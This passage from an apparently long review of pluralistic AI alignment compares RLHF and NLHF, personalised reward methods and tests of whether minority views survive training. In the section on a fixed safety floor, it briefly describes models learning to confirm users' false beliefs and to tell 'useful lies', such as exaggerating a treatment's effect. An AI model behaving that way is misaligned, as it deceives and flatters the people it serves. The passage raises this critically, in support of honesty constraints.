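Gölz and colleagues raise a related concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs aren't independent either.

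All of these are worst cases, using populations designed to make a method fail. Gölz and colleagues didn't train any language models, so their results don't show how often ordinary preference data look like this. They also analyse one prompt at a time and don't consider how a model generalises to new prompts. The exponential loss depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy gives. When the two match, the only known lower bound for RLHF is much milder, at about η, and its true distortion is an open question.

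### When more than half of people agree

The guarantee also doesn't mean that NLHF does better than RLHF in every population. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure of RLHF because a majority ranks blue first, and NLHF would choose blue.

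But suppose the three people value blue at 1 and red at 0.9, and the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red then gives an average welfare of 0.94 and blue 0.6, and choosing blue gives two people no value. Whether RLHF has failed depends on whether the goal is to respect majority votes or to serve people well.

In the 60/40 example, NLHF fails in the same way as RLHF. Sixty per cent of people prefer A to both the compromise C and the minority's favourite B, so A is a Condorcet winner. Without a KL penalty, NLHF gives A all the probability. Average welfare is then 0.6, although 0.8 was possible, and the minority gets nothing. The best possible welfare is 1.33 times what NLHF achieves, a gap well within its guarantee at η = 5 or 10, so even a method with the best possible guarantee can ignore 40 per cent of the population.

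That example assumes people always choose the answer they prefer. If their choices instead follow the logistic function with η at 5, C beats A with 55 per cent of the vote, because many in the majority have only a slight preference between the two. C stays ahead until η reaches about 8. Less reliable voters can therefore help a compromise win, but a developer shouldn't count on voters being unreliable by the right amount.

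NLHF does find compromises when no majority shares a first choice. Suppose the three groups in the cycle can also choose a fourth answer, K, which everyone ranks second. K beats A, B and C by two to one, because each of those is the first choice of only one group, so NLHF always gives K. A minority is in a much weaker position when more than half of the population shares a first choice, because that choice then wins every vote.

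A KL penalty makes the result less extreme. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that makes the answers equally likely, NLHF gives A 58 per cent of the time, C 25 per cent and B 17 per cent, compared with 93, 6 and 0.4 per cent under PPO. But β isn't comparable between the two methods, because NLHF's rewards are differences between vote shares, whereas PPO's are on a logarithmic scale. At β = 0.02, NLHF gives A about 99 per cent of the time.

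### Majority winners or a proportional spread

Munos and colleagues believe that the Nash solution can be closer to the diversity of human preferences than the RLHF solution. Their example is a cycle, where NLHF varies its answers because no answer beats all the others, and each third of the population gets its favourite a third of the time. But NLHF doesn't generally give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. In a 51/49 vote between two answers, unregularised NLHF never gives the one that 49 per cent of people prefer.

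No change to the training can make a policy both follow the majority and match the split of preferences in the population. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, following the majority means always giving A, while matching the population means giving A only 60 per cent of the time.

A developer who prefers the second goal can get close to it with a strong KL penalty. For two answers that the reference policy makes equally likely, the odds at NLHF's equilibrium are

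exp((A's vote share − ½) / β).

At β = 0.25, the model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time when the vote is 60/40, and 69 per cent of the time when it is 70/30. The match is worse for lopsided votes. With a 90/10 vote, the model gives A only 83 per cent of the time, and an answer that everybody rejects still appears in 12 per cent of replies. Replacing the vote share in the reward with the logarithm of the vote odds, and setting β to 1, would match every split between two answers. However, this modified game has no advantage over PPO at β = 1 when one Bradley–Terry score per answer fits all the votes, because both then have the same solution.

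With three or more answers, pooled votes may not determine the spread of first choices to match. Suppose half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both populations, so a preference model trained on unlimited pooled comparisons would be identical for the two. But B is the first choice of nobody in the first population and of half the people in the second. To match first choices, a developer needs to know which votes came from the same person.

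## Adapting to each user, or keeping a spread of answers

If a developer knows which votes came from the same person, the model can learn what each user wants and answer accordingly. A model can instead show the population's disagreement in its output, even if the votes are anonymous.

### Inferring what a user wants from a few comparisons

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model an extra input, z, which is a short list of numbers describing the user. An encoder network computes z from a few of the user's comparisons. The numbers have no preset meaning and capture whatever helps predict that user's choices.

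For each number in z, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread. A wide spread means that the comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty about the user. The system draws z from this range, and the reward model predicts

P(this user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a set of scores for each user instead of one set for everybody. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

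average of log P(the user's choice, given z) − KL(inferred range of z ‖ prior).

The first term favours values of z that predict the user's choices well. The second keeps the inferred range close to a prior shared by all users, so that the encoder doesn't overfit to a few votes.

To train the policy, the developer draws a z from the prior, gives it to the policy with the prompt, and scores the answer with r(answer, z). When a new user labels a few comparisons, the encoder infers their z, and the policy uses it to answer their prompts. The developer can still use PPO, because it still receives one number per answer. A small β also does less harm here than with a pooled reward, because if z is right, the policy concentrates on the answer that this particular user prefers.

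Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for all users. They replaced the raw reward with the average predicted chance that this user would prefer the answer to other answers in the data. This is a Borda score for a single person, which always lies between 0 and 1.

They tested the reward models on simulated users who each judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and removed the comparisons on which all users agreed. With two types of user and GPT-2, a standard reward model predicted 49.8 per cent of choices correctly and VPL 74.8 per cent. With four types, the figures were 53.5 and 61.5 per cent, so VPL's advantage fell from 25 percentage points to 8. The language-model experiments measured only how well the reward models predicted choices. They trained policies only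 on simulated robotics tasks, using an offline algorithm instead of PPO.

### Too few comparisons from a rare user

Inferring a user's views takes more evidence when those views are rare. Suppose members of a minority pick the minority's answer in 80 per cent of comparisons, and everybody else picks it in 20 per cent. The table shows the chance that a new user belongs to the minority if they have picked its answer every time so far.

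| Comparisons so far | Minority is 40% of users | Minority is 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 3 | 98% | 39% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91% |

After three comparisons, the best guess about a member of the 1 per cent group is still that they belong to the majority. A policy trained with a small β then puts almost all its probability on the wrong answer.

VPL can choose the set of comparisons whose labels would reveal the most about z. In the robotics tests, it performed as well with these comparisons as with twice as many random ones. But VPL can choose useful comparisons about a minority's concerns only if the training data include enough examples from that minority for the encoder to learn what distinguishes it.

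The encoder can also fail to tell any users apart, a problem called posterior collapse. Everyone then gets roughly the same z, the reward model doesn't use it, and the result is an ordinary pooled reward.

### Steerable policies from anonymous votes

VPL requires data showing which comparisons came from the same rater. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to do without this information in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Their method, P3L, builds on a 2025 proposal by Luo and colleagues to describe each person's reward as a weighted mixture of a few shared directions.

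P3L first turns each behaviour into a list of numbers, φ. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these differences vary most. It keeps each direction and its reverse. For example, one direction might represent "more car access" and its reverse "less car access".

A new user answers some comparisons, and each direction w gets a weight proportional to

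exp(average of log σ(w · (φ(winner) − φ(loser)))).

Each direction's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it would give to the user's choices if it were the only reward. If that mean is 90 per cent for one direction and 10 per cent for its reverse, the first gets nine times the weight. The weighted sum of the directions is the user's reward, and reinforcement learning then uses it to train a policy for that user.

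This is consistent with the proofs that single anonymous comparisons can't reveal how preferences vary. Reversing a vote only changes the sign of a difference, and PCA uses squared variation, which removes the sign. The crowd's votes therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which is zero when two equal camps want opposite things. The anonymous version mostly learns how the compared behaviours differ, and the new user's own answers supply nearly everything about what that user wants. A feature that matters to a small community but seldom varies in the data may be missing from the directions.

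Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving and robotics tasks, with simulated users who each wanted one thing. In the hardest kitchen task, for example, one user wanted the robot to open the microwave and another wanted it to move the kettle. The table compares the methods on new users' choices and on the trained robot's success.

| Test | One reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L with rater IDs |
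|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with four goals: choices predicted | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Kitchen with two tasks: choices predicted | 50.0% | 50.4% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Kitchen with two tasks: success | 27.4% | 36.3% | 33.4% | 83.4% |
| Kitchen with four tasks: choices predicted | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| Kitchen with four tasks: success | 0% | 10.3% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

Anonymity barely reduced accuracy in predicting choices but made the kitchen robots behave much worse. Accurate predictions of a user's votes are therefore weak evidence that a policy will serve that user. VPL's poor results should also be treated with some caution, because Kalra and colleagues ran it on tasks with long sequences of actions. They saw posterior collapse when VPL processed many comparisons at once, and on one task they cut the number to one, which gives the encoder little information.

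The researchers used PPO only for the driving task. One simulated driver wanted speed and another wanted the right-hand lane, and the anonymous version served both better than a single reward did. The third driver, who wanted to avoid collisions, did much worse under the anonymous version, averaging −20.5 against −6.3 under the single reward. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the data contained too little variety in this kind of driving.

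P3L also needed comparisons from each new user, ranging from 15 in the simplest task to 250 in the most complex. Few people would label 250 pairs of answers before using a chatbot, and training a separate language-model policy for each user would be expensive.

### A policy for each type, and one for everybody

EM-DPO, from Chidambaram and colleagues, assumes a limited number of user types and trains one policy for each. MaxMin-RLHF puts every rater in exactly one group, whereas EM-DPO gives each rater a probability of belonging to each type:

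P(type k) is proportional to (share of type k) × P(all of the rater's choices under policy k).

It then retrains each policy with DPO, weighting each rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that policy's type, and repeats both steps. If a rater has a 70 per cent chance of being the first type and a 30 per cent chance of being the second, their comparisons count towards the two policies in those proportions. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model for each type, but a developer could fit those reward models and run PPO against each.

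If the system can identify a new user's type, it can give them the policy that fits them best. For users whose type is unknown, or who have to share one policy, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies to minimise the largest regret across groups. A group's regret is how far its average reward falls short of what it would get under its own best policy.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights for all types, trains the shared policy on a few batches of weighted comparisons, and measures each type's regret. It then sets each type's weight in proportion to exp(regret × step size), so the worst-served type counts more in the next batches.

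The first test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate raters. The largest regret was 3.18 under a single DPO policy and 1.73 under the min–max policy, a reduction of 46 per cent. On a second dataset, with simulated personalities, it fell 17 per cent, from 4.14 to 3.44. Separate policies predicted choices slightly better than the single policy for Britain and Pakistan, but slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico.

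The personality test also shows how hard it is to find types from sparse data. Two groups, each 30 per cent of users, wanted exactly opposite things, and each user made one choice. When users picked between two options, EM-DPO's policies predicted 51.5 and 55 per cent of the two groups' choices. When users picked from three, the policies predicted 58.4 per cent for both groups. Policies trained on large amounts of data with the true types predicted 76 and 77.3 per cent. Most of the gap remained even though three options make the types identifiable in theory.

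### Reward models that vote like the population

A developer can also keep the disagreement without trying to work out who holds which view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small set of rewards, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that favour A equals the share of people who prefer A. They measure the error as

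average of (weight of rewards favouring A − share of people preferring A)².

In the example with a compromise, 60 per cent of people rank the answers A, C, B and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Two rewards are enough to match this population, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Together they predict that A beats C, C beats B and A beats B by 60 to 40, as in the population. A single reward with the majority's ranking would predict 100 to 0 for each pair, a squared error of 0.16.

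The developer can then run PPO once for each reward. With a small β, one policy nearly always answers A and the other B. If the system picks a policy at random for each reply, according to the weights, users see A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. As advice, this is worse for everyone than the compromise, C, which has a value of 0.8 for both groups. The majority gets an average value of 0.6 and the minority 0.4.

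A calibrated set can also misrepresent people's first choices, because pooled votes don't determine those choices. Suppose a set contains three rewards. The first has a weight of 0.2 and ranks the answers A, C, B from best to worst. The other two have weights of 0.4 each, and rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is again 60 to 40, so this set is also perfectly calibrated. But its policies would give C in 40 per cent of replies, though none of the people rank C first, and would never give B.

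Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needs to grow only in proportion to 1/error. The intuition comes from opinion polls. If a developer could copy the rankings of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 people would bring it down to 0.01. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set of rewards in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

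The squared error can be small even when the set of rewards leaves out a small minority. If 1 per cent of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, leaving them out adds only 0.0001 to the error. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove "outlier" rewards, which disagree with people much more often than the best available reward does, while keeping the set nearly calibrated. They intend this to exclude extreme views. But if 95 per cent of people share one ranking and 5 per cent hold its reverse, the minority's ranking disagrees with 19 times as many people as the majority's does. The rule can then remove the minority's ranking because it is rare, even if it is reasonable.

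In practice, the algorithm builds the set one reward model at a time. The first learns from the recorded vote shares, and each later one learns from the set's remaining errors. After each addition, the algorithm recalculates all the weights. The experiments used four datasets, with eight reward models trained on each, starting from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single fixed ranking could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six.

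Part of this advantage comes from the choice of baseline. A single Bradley–Terry reward can also match a 60/40 vote. PPO with a small β would then concentrate on the majority's answer, but the experiment didn't include PPO.

Halpern and colleagues checked whether the rewards differed by having each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were clearly distinct. This could mean that the rewards reflect different viewpoints, but inaccurate reward models would also produce different rankings. To tell a viewpoint from random error, a developer would have to ask people whether any of the rewards consistently matches what they want.

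### Showing several viewpoints together

The system can query all the policies instead of picking one, and show their answers side by side. Halpern and colleagues suggest this for open-ended advice and policy discussions. It requires one generation per policy, and in the 60/40 example the list would contain A and B but not C, because neither policy favours the compromise. They also suggest combining the answers into a consensus statement, which could produce C, but what counts as common ground would then depend on the model that writes the statement.

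*Modular Pluralism*, a 2024 framework by Feng and colleagues, gets different viewpoints from separate language models. Poddar and colleagues describe these as smaller models trained on data from particular communities or users. A larger model can summarise what they write, use the one that fits a user's request, or weight their answers by population share. To add a community, the developer trains one more small model and can leave the main model's PPO training unchanged.

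This keeps a community's view from being outvoted in one shared reward, but only if that community has a model. The text also has to come from people who represent the community. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an online community may reflect self-selection, so the people who write most may differ from the other members. The main model can also shorten or soften a view in the final summary if its own training made that view unlikely.

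Prompting one model to answer as several people would take less compute than training several models. But Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers and miss differences between groups.

### What the methods need

The methods in this table differ in how much they ask of raters and users.

| Method | Training data | What a new user supplies | Can PPO stay? |
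|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Several comparisons from each rater, linked by an ID | A few comparisons | Yes, with z as an input |
| P3L, anonymous | Comparisons without IDs | 15 to 250 comparisons in the tests | Yes, with a new run for each user |
| EM-DPO | Several comparisons per rater, or a choice among three answers | Enough choices to identify a type, or nothing for the shared policy | Yes, if the developer fits a reward for each type |
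| Calibrated rewards | Several raters for each comparison, without IDs | Nothing, or a stated viewpoint | Yes, with one run per reward |
| Community models | Text from each community | Nothing, or a stated viewpoint | Yes, for the main model |

None of these approaches removes the conflict when people have to share one answer. If a city asks a model to draft its policy on car-free streets, the model has no single user's z to use. Picking a policy at random would leave the decision to chance, and listing the positions would leave the city without a draft. The developer still needs a rule for combining people's interests, such as maximizing average welfare or minimizing the maximum regret.

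### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences wherever they can. Her strongest argument is that pooling people's preferences on many questions produces a model that suits few of them. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer direct answers, 60 per cent prefer short ones and 60 per cent prefer informal ones. If these preferences are independent, only 22 per cent of users have all three.

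She describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, because people with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses. This is convincing when an answer affects only the person who reads it, such as when one user gets equations and another gets analogies. It is less convincing when the answer shapes how people vote on car-free streets, because their neighbours also live with the result.

Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting a user's product ratings or writing headlines in their style. These gains are evidence that personalisation helps models adapt to tastes and habits, but they provide little evidence about how it handles conflicts between values.

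Personalisation can also go wrong when a model guesses a user's views. If it knows only that a user drives a delivery van, it may assume that he opposes car-free streets, though he might welcome having fewer cars in his way. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given a demographic label can rely on stereotypes instead of observed preferences. They consider such labels more useful for defining a population and checking how well a model represents it than for predicting one member's views. Asking the user avoids the stereotype but takes some of their time.

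Even an accurate guess can narrow what people see. A user who always gets answers that match their views has less reason to consider others. The system may also keep adapting to preferences the user no longer has. If a cyclist injures her leg and starts to need a car, a model that only shows her answers for cyclists will collect little evidence of the change. Gârbacea accepts that filter bubbles, fixed values, and manipulation are real risks, but thinks developers can manage them by limiting how far a model adapts. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of rewards small partly to avoid echo chambers, though a user who always gets the same policy would still see only one viewpoint.

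### A fixed floor, and who sets it

A model shouldn't serve some preferences at all. A group that wants the model to insult other people has high regret under any decent policy, so min–max regret would keep increasing that group's weight. Gârbacea proposes keeping universal safety constraints and personalising within them. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) go further and argue that these limits should come first, with pluralism allowed only once they are met.

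Under their floor, the model's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Tone, language and conventions can vary, as can many trade-offs between values. On car-free streets, the floor would forbid invented accident figures but allow all three positions.

Kazeev and Phan's main reason is that people say they want accuracy and honesty but often reward agreement. Personalisation could make this worse. If a user keeps choosing answers that confirm a false belief about vaccines, VPL can infer a z that favours such answers, and PPO will then train the model to produce more of them. The floor therefore relies on tests other than approval, such as forecasting scores for accuracy, real outcomes for competence and, for honesty, checks of whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities.

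They treat honesty as a constraint because a model that optimises outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade patients to keep taking it. If honesty were one term in a sum, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. A constraint rules out the lie whatever the benefit, and the model can decline to answer if no answer meets all the constraints. Adding a dishonesty penalty to PPO's reward would only approximate this, since PPO would still reinforce a lie if the rest of the reward outweighed the penalty.

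Someone still has to set the floor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan object that people whose values violate the floor could use the negotiation to get those values endorsed. But to exclude such people, a developer must first decide what the floor is without them.

Lawfulness is the hardest part to defend to minorities, because majorities have more influence over the law. If a country bans a religious minority's practices, a model that follows the law disadvantages that minority. Kazeev and Phan reply that they are defending predictable, impartial rules, not the justice of every statute, and that most lawbreaking is self-interested, such as fraud and bribery. That is a good reason to refuse help with a bribe, but it doesn't settle what the model should tell a member of the religious minority.

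Kazeev and Phan also concede that a model's institutions and markets affect how strictly it can apply the floor. Because users would abandon an assistant that refused to write any sales pitch, Kazeev and Phan would let it write a persuasive one but not invent a testimonial. Where a government requires models to endorse particular claims, the developer has to comply or leave the market.

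## Testing whether minority values survived training

Any of these training methods can produce a model that serves a minority badly, and the final model's answers don't show where the problem arose. If a chatbot never recommends keeping cars on a city's streets, the view may have been missing before reinforcement learning began, the reward model may have scored it too low, or a small β may have let PPO remove it. Each problem needs a different fix. To find the cause, a developer can give the model the same prompts at every stage of training.

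### Comparing the stages

The test uses four models: the base model, the fine-tuned model that serves as PPO's reference policy, the reward model and the final policy. For each prompt, the developer samples a few hundred answers from every model except the reward model, which doesn't write text, and readers sort the answers by the position each one expresses.

A test needs to sample many replies to the same prompt, because a policy that takes the minority's side in 40 per cent of replies can have the same most likely answer as one that never does. Ali and colleagues generated their test answers at temperature 0, a setting that removes the randomness from sampling, so their toxicity results don't show how widely the models' answers varied. Even if a view appears in none of 300 samples, its true share of the policy's replies could be as high as 1 per cent.

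The reward model then scores the sampled answers, along with some written by people who hold the minority view, in case no model produced an answer expressing that view. Members of each group compare the same answers, which shows whether the scores match each group's choices.

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The base model gives the view, but the fine-tuned model doesn't | The demonstrations used for fine-tuning | Count how often the demonstrations express the view |
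| Neither model gives the view | Pretraining, or the wording of the prompt | Ask for the view explicitly |
| The reward model predicts most groups' choices well, but not one group's | Too little data from that group, or pooling | Fit a reward model to that group's comparisons alone |
| Reward gaps are small, but the final policy is almost certain | A small β | Train again with a larger β |
| The view should have survived at this β, but it didn't | The PPO run itself | Sample more answers per prompt and test earlier checkpoints |

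If a reward model trained only on one group's comparisons predicts that group's held-out choices well, pooling the group's data with everyone else's caused the shared model's low accuracy on those choices. If the group's own model also predicts them badly, the group supplied too few comparisons, or its members answered carelessly or disagree with each other.

The formula for PPO's best policy helps a developer tell whether a minority view was lost because β was small or because the training run was faulty. Suppose raters split 60/40, the reward gap is 0.405, and the reference policy takes the minority's side in 20 per cent of replies. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the final policy will take that side in 0.4 per cent of replies. If the developer observes that share, the small β explains the loss, and β = 1 would have kept the view in 14 per cent of replies. If the reference policy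 had taken the minority's side in only 0.4 per cent of replies, even equal rewards would have left that share unchanged.

This calculation treats each position as one answer. If each position can be worded in many ways, the developer has to average exp(reward / β) over the sampled answers. At a small β, a few high-scoring answers dominate that average, so the prediction becomes unreliable.

Base models are also awkward to test because they only continue text. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) didn't score their base models on survey questions before training. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to reply with an option number. A developer who does give a base model multiple-choice questions should vary the order of the options, because the model may favour a particular number whichever answer it stands for.

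### What each measure misses

Reward-model accuracy by group is the share of a group's held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. The highest possible accuracy depends on how much the group's members agree. If 60 per cent of them prefer A to B, no single score can predict more than 60 per cent of their choices on that pair. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. Gaps of 0.1 and 1 count the same, but at β = 0.1 the first multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 2.7, and the second by 22,000.

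A group's win rate is how often its members prefer the final policy's answers to the reference policy's. Better writing can raise this rate even if the position the answers take has become worse for the group. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, for example, improvements in general quality probably raised both groups' win rates. Asking members about the position and the writing separately would help distinguish the two effects.

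The worst-group gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups' results. It is zero when a model serves every group equally badly, so it should be reported with the worst group's score. Chance also inflates the gap. If ten groups all have a true win rate of 50 per cent and each makes 100 comparisons, the lowest measured rate will average about 42 per cent and the highest about 58. A developer should therefore retest the apparent worst group with new data.

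Researchers often measure how far a model's answers are from survey responses. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, number the options on a survey question in order and calculate

score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (number of options − 1),

averaged over questions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average number of steps along the scale by which probability has to move to turn the model's distribution into the people's. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

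This measure works less well for a divided population. Suppose half of the people choose "a great deal" and half choose "not at all". A model that always gives one of those answers scores 0.5, and so does a model that always gives one of the middle answers.

Total variation distance measures how much probability would have to move between answers for a model's predictions to match a group's responses, regardless of how far apart those answers are. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which a group splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three answers and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend reporting rare answers separately. They also point to a 2026 measure called Cultural Divergence Preservation, which measures whether a model flattens or exaggerates the differences between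 countries.

For replies that set out several positions, Wu and Bodhwani define two measures:

coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views,

validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply.

If people support four views and a reply gives five, three of which have support, coverage is 75 per cent (three of the four supported views) and validity is 60 per cent (three of the five views given). If only coverage were measured, a model could improve its result by listing every view it can invent. Both measures depend on who supplied the list of supported views, and a view counts as covered even if the reply gives it one sentence and its rival three paragraphs. In Wu and Bodhwani's survey of 70 works, the four that met their criteria for this kind of pluralism all used a whole population as the reference, rather than a country or subgroup.

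A model's success at taking a requested viewpoint is

distance to the group by default − distance to the group when asked to speak for it.

Suppose 60 per cent of a group supports a policy. A model supports it 50 per cent of the time by default, and 95 per cent of the time when asked to answer as a member of the group. The model's answers have moved in the right direction, but their distance from the group's has grown from 0.1 to 0.35, so the result is −0.25. The test should also include questions on which groups agree, because a model that changes its answer on those is showing a difference that doesn't exist.

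### How many comparisons a test needs

If a model wins half of n independent comparisons, the 95 per cent margin of error on its win rate is about 0.98 / √n. With 100 comparisons, that is about 10 percentage points either way, and halving it takes 400 comparisons.

Telling two models apart takes more data. For true rates p and q, the number of independent answers needed from each model is about

7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)².

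This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Aim | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a win rate near 50% to within 10 points | About 100 comparisons |
| Measure it to within 5 points | About 385 comparisons |
| Tell 50% from 60% | About 385 per model |
| Tell 50% from 55% | About 1,560 per model |
| Tell 33% from 34% | About 35,000 per model |

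These figures apply to each group separately. A developer recruiting at random would need about 7,700 people to find 385 from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. Collecting more comparisons from each person helps less than collecting the same number from new people, because one person's choices resemble each other. If ten people each make ten comparisons and choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 comparisons are worth about 36 independent ones, and the margin of error is 16 percentage points instead of the 10 that 100 independent comparisons would give.

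The same applies to prompts. A thousand answers about car-free streets show accurately how a model responds on that topic, but reveal little about how it responds on religion or immigration. Using the same prompts and raters for both models usually reduces the sample needed, because differences between prompts and raters then partly cancel out.

Survey data have errors too. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a group's percentages depend on the number of members surveyed, the weighting, the question's wording and the date. If a survey reached only 50 members of a group, a model could be 10 points from the published figure and still match the group's true opinion exactly.

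### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from US surveys by the Pew Research Center. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs by reading the probability each model gave to each option's letter. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched those of some of the groups, where 1 would be a perfect match.

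| Model | Very conservative | Very liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.697 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.734 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande (base) | 0.805 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

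OpenAI's tuned models matched every group in the table less well than its base model did, and the drop was largest for conservatives and people on low incomes. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, typically gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to one option. Its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. AI21's tuned model changed much less, so tuning on human feedback didn't always have this effect.

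All nine models poorly matched the views of people aged 65 or over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors included almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the mismatch, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated the data for its commercial models.

They also asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved closer to the groups' answers, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

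GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, extends this kind of test to national surveys. Tuned models concentrated their probability on a few options, while people's answers were more spread out. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues used two datasets to compare models before and after alignment training. On both, almost all the models were closer to human answers before the training.

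*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) complicates this result. In the study, versions of Llama 2 gave five open-ended answers to each of a set of yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, and each answer was classed as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Training made the chat model's five answers more alike than the base model's, and so worse at matching the spread of opinion, but it also made each answer more likely to present both sides.

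### Following opinions through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, come closest to the stage-by-stage test, and their experiments include PPO. They wrote 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, based on prompts from the PRISM dataset, and sampled five answers to each at many points during training. GPT-4o then estimated whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

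Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9 per cent of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised supportive answers by 15 points and left neutral ones almost unchanged. Each shift matched the leaning of its dataset, as 72 per cent of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

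Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training afterwards changed little, which fits some of their results better than others. When they ran PPO on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. A 20-point rise could matter a great deal to people who hold the opposing view. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that changes are usually small because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets tend to take the same position and differ mainly in style.

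Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of answers in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, while PPO didn't change it. When the opposing answer was always preferred, PPO lowered support by only 2 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty, and reducing the penalty's weight, β, did allow larger changes. But PPO and DPO have the same target at the same β, so the difference probably comes more from the settings and how far each run progressed toward that target than from the objective. A PPO run can therefore fail to learn even a unanimous preference. This failure protects a minority view only if the reference policy already expresses it.

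Reward models themselves favor some opinions over others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the answer options in OpinionQA and in questions based on PRISM, then converted the scores into probabilities. The match with PRISM respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the models. These figures call for caution because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would change its probabilities without changing how it ranks the answers.

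The order in which the reward models matched different groups was more consistent. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, whereas OpenAI's tuned models best matched educated liberals. These results don't conflict, because the reward models and the chat models came from different developers. But a developer can't assume that all reward models lean the same way. Elle also found no evidence that naming a target group in the prompt could correct the reward models' leanings.

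### When the training data favour one group

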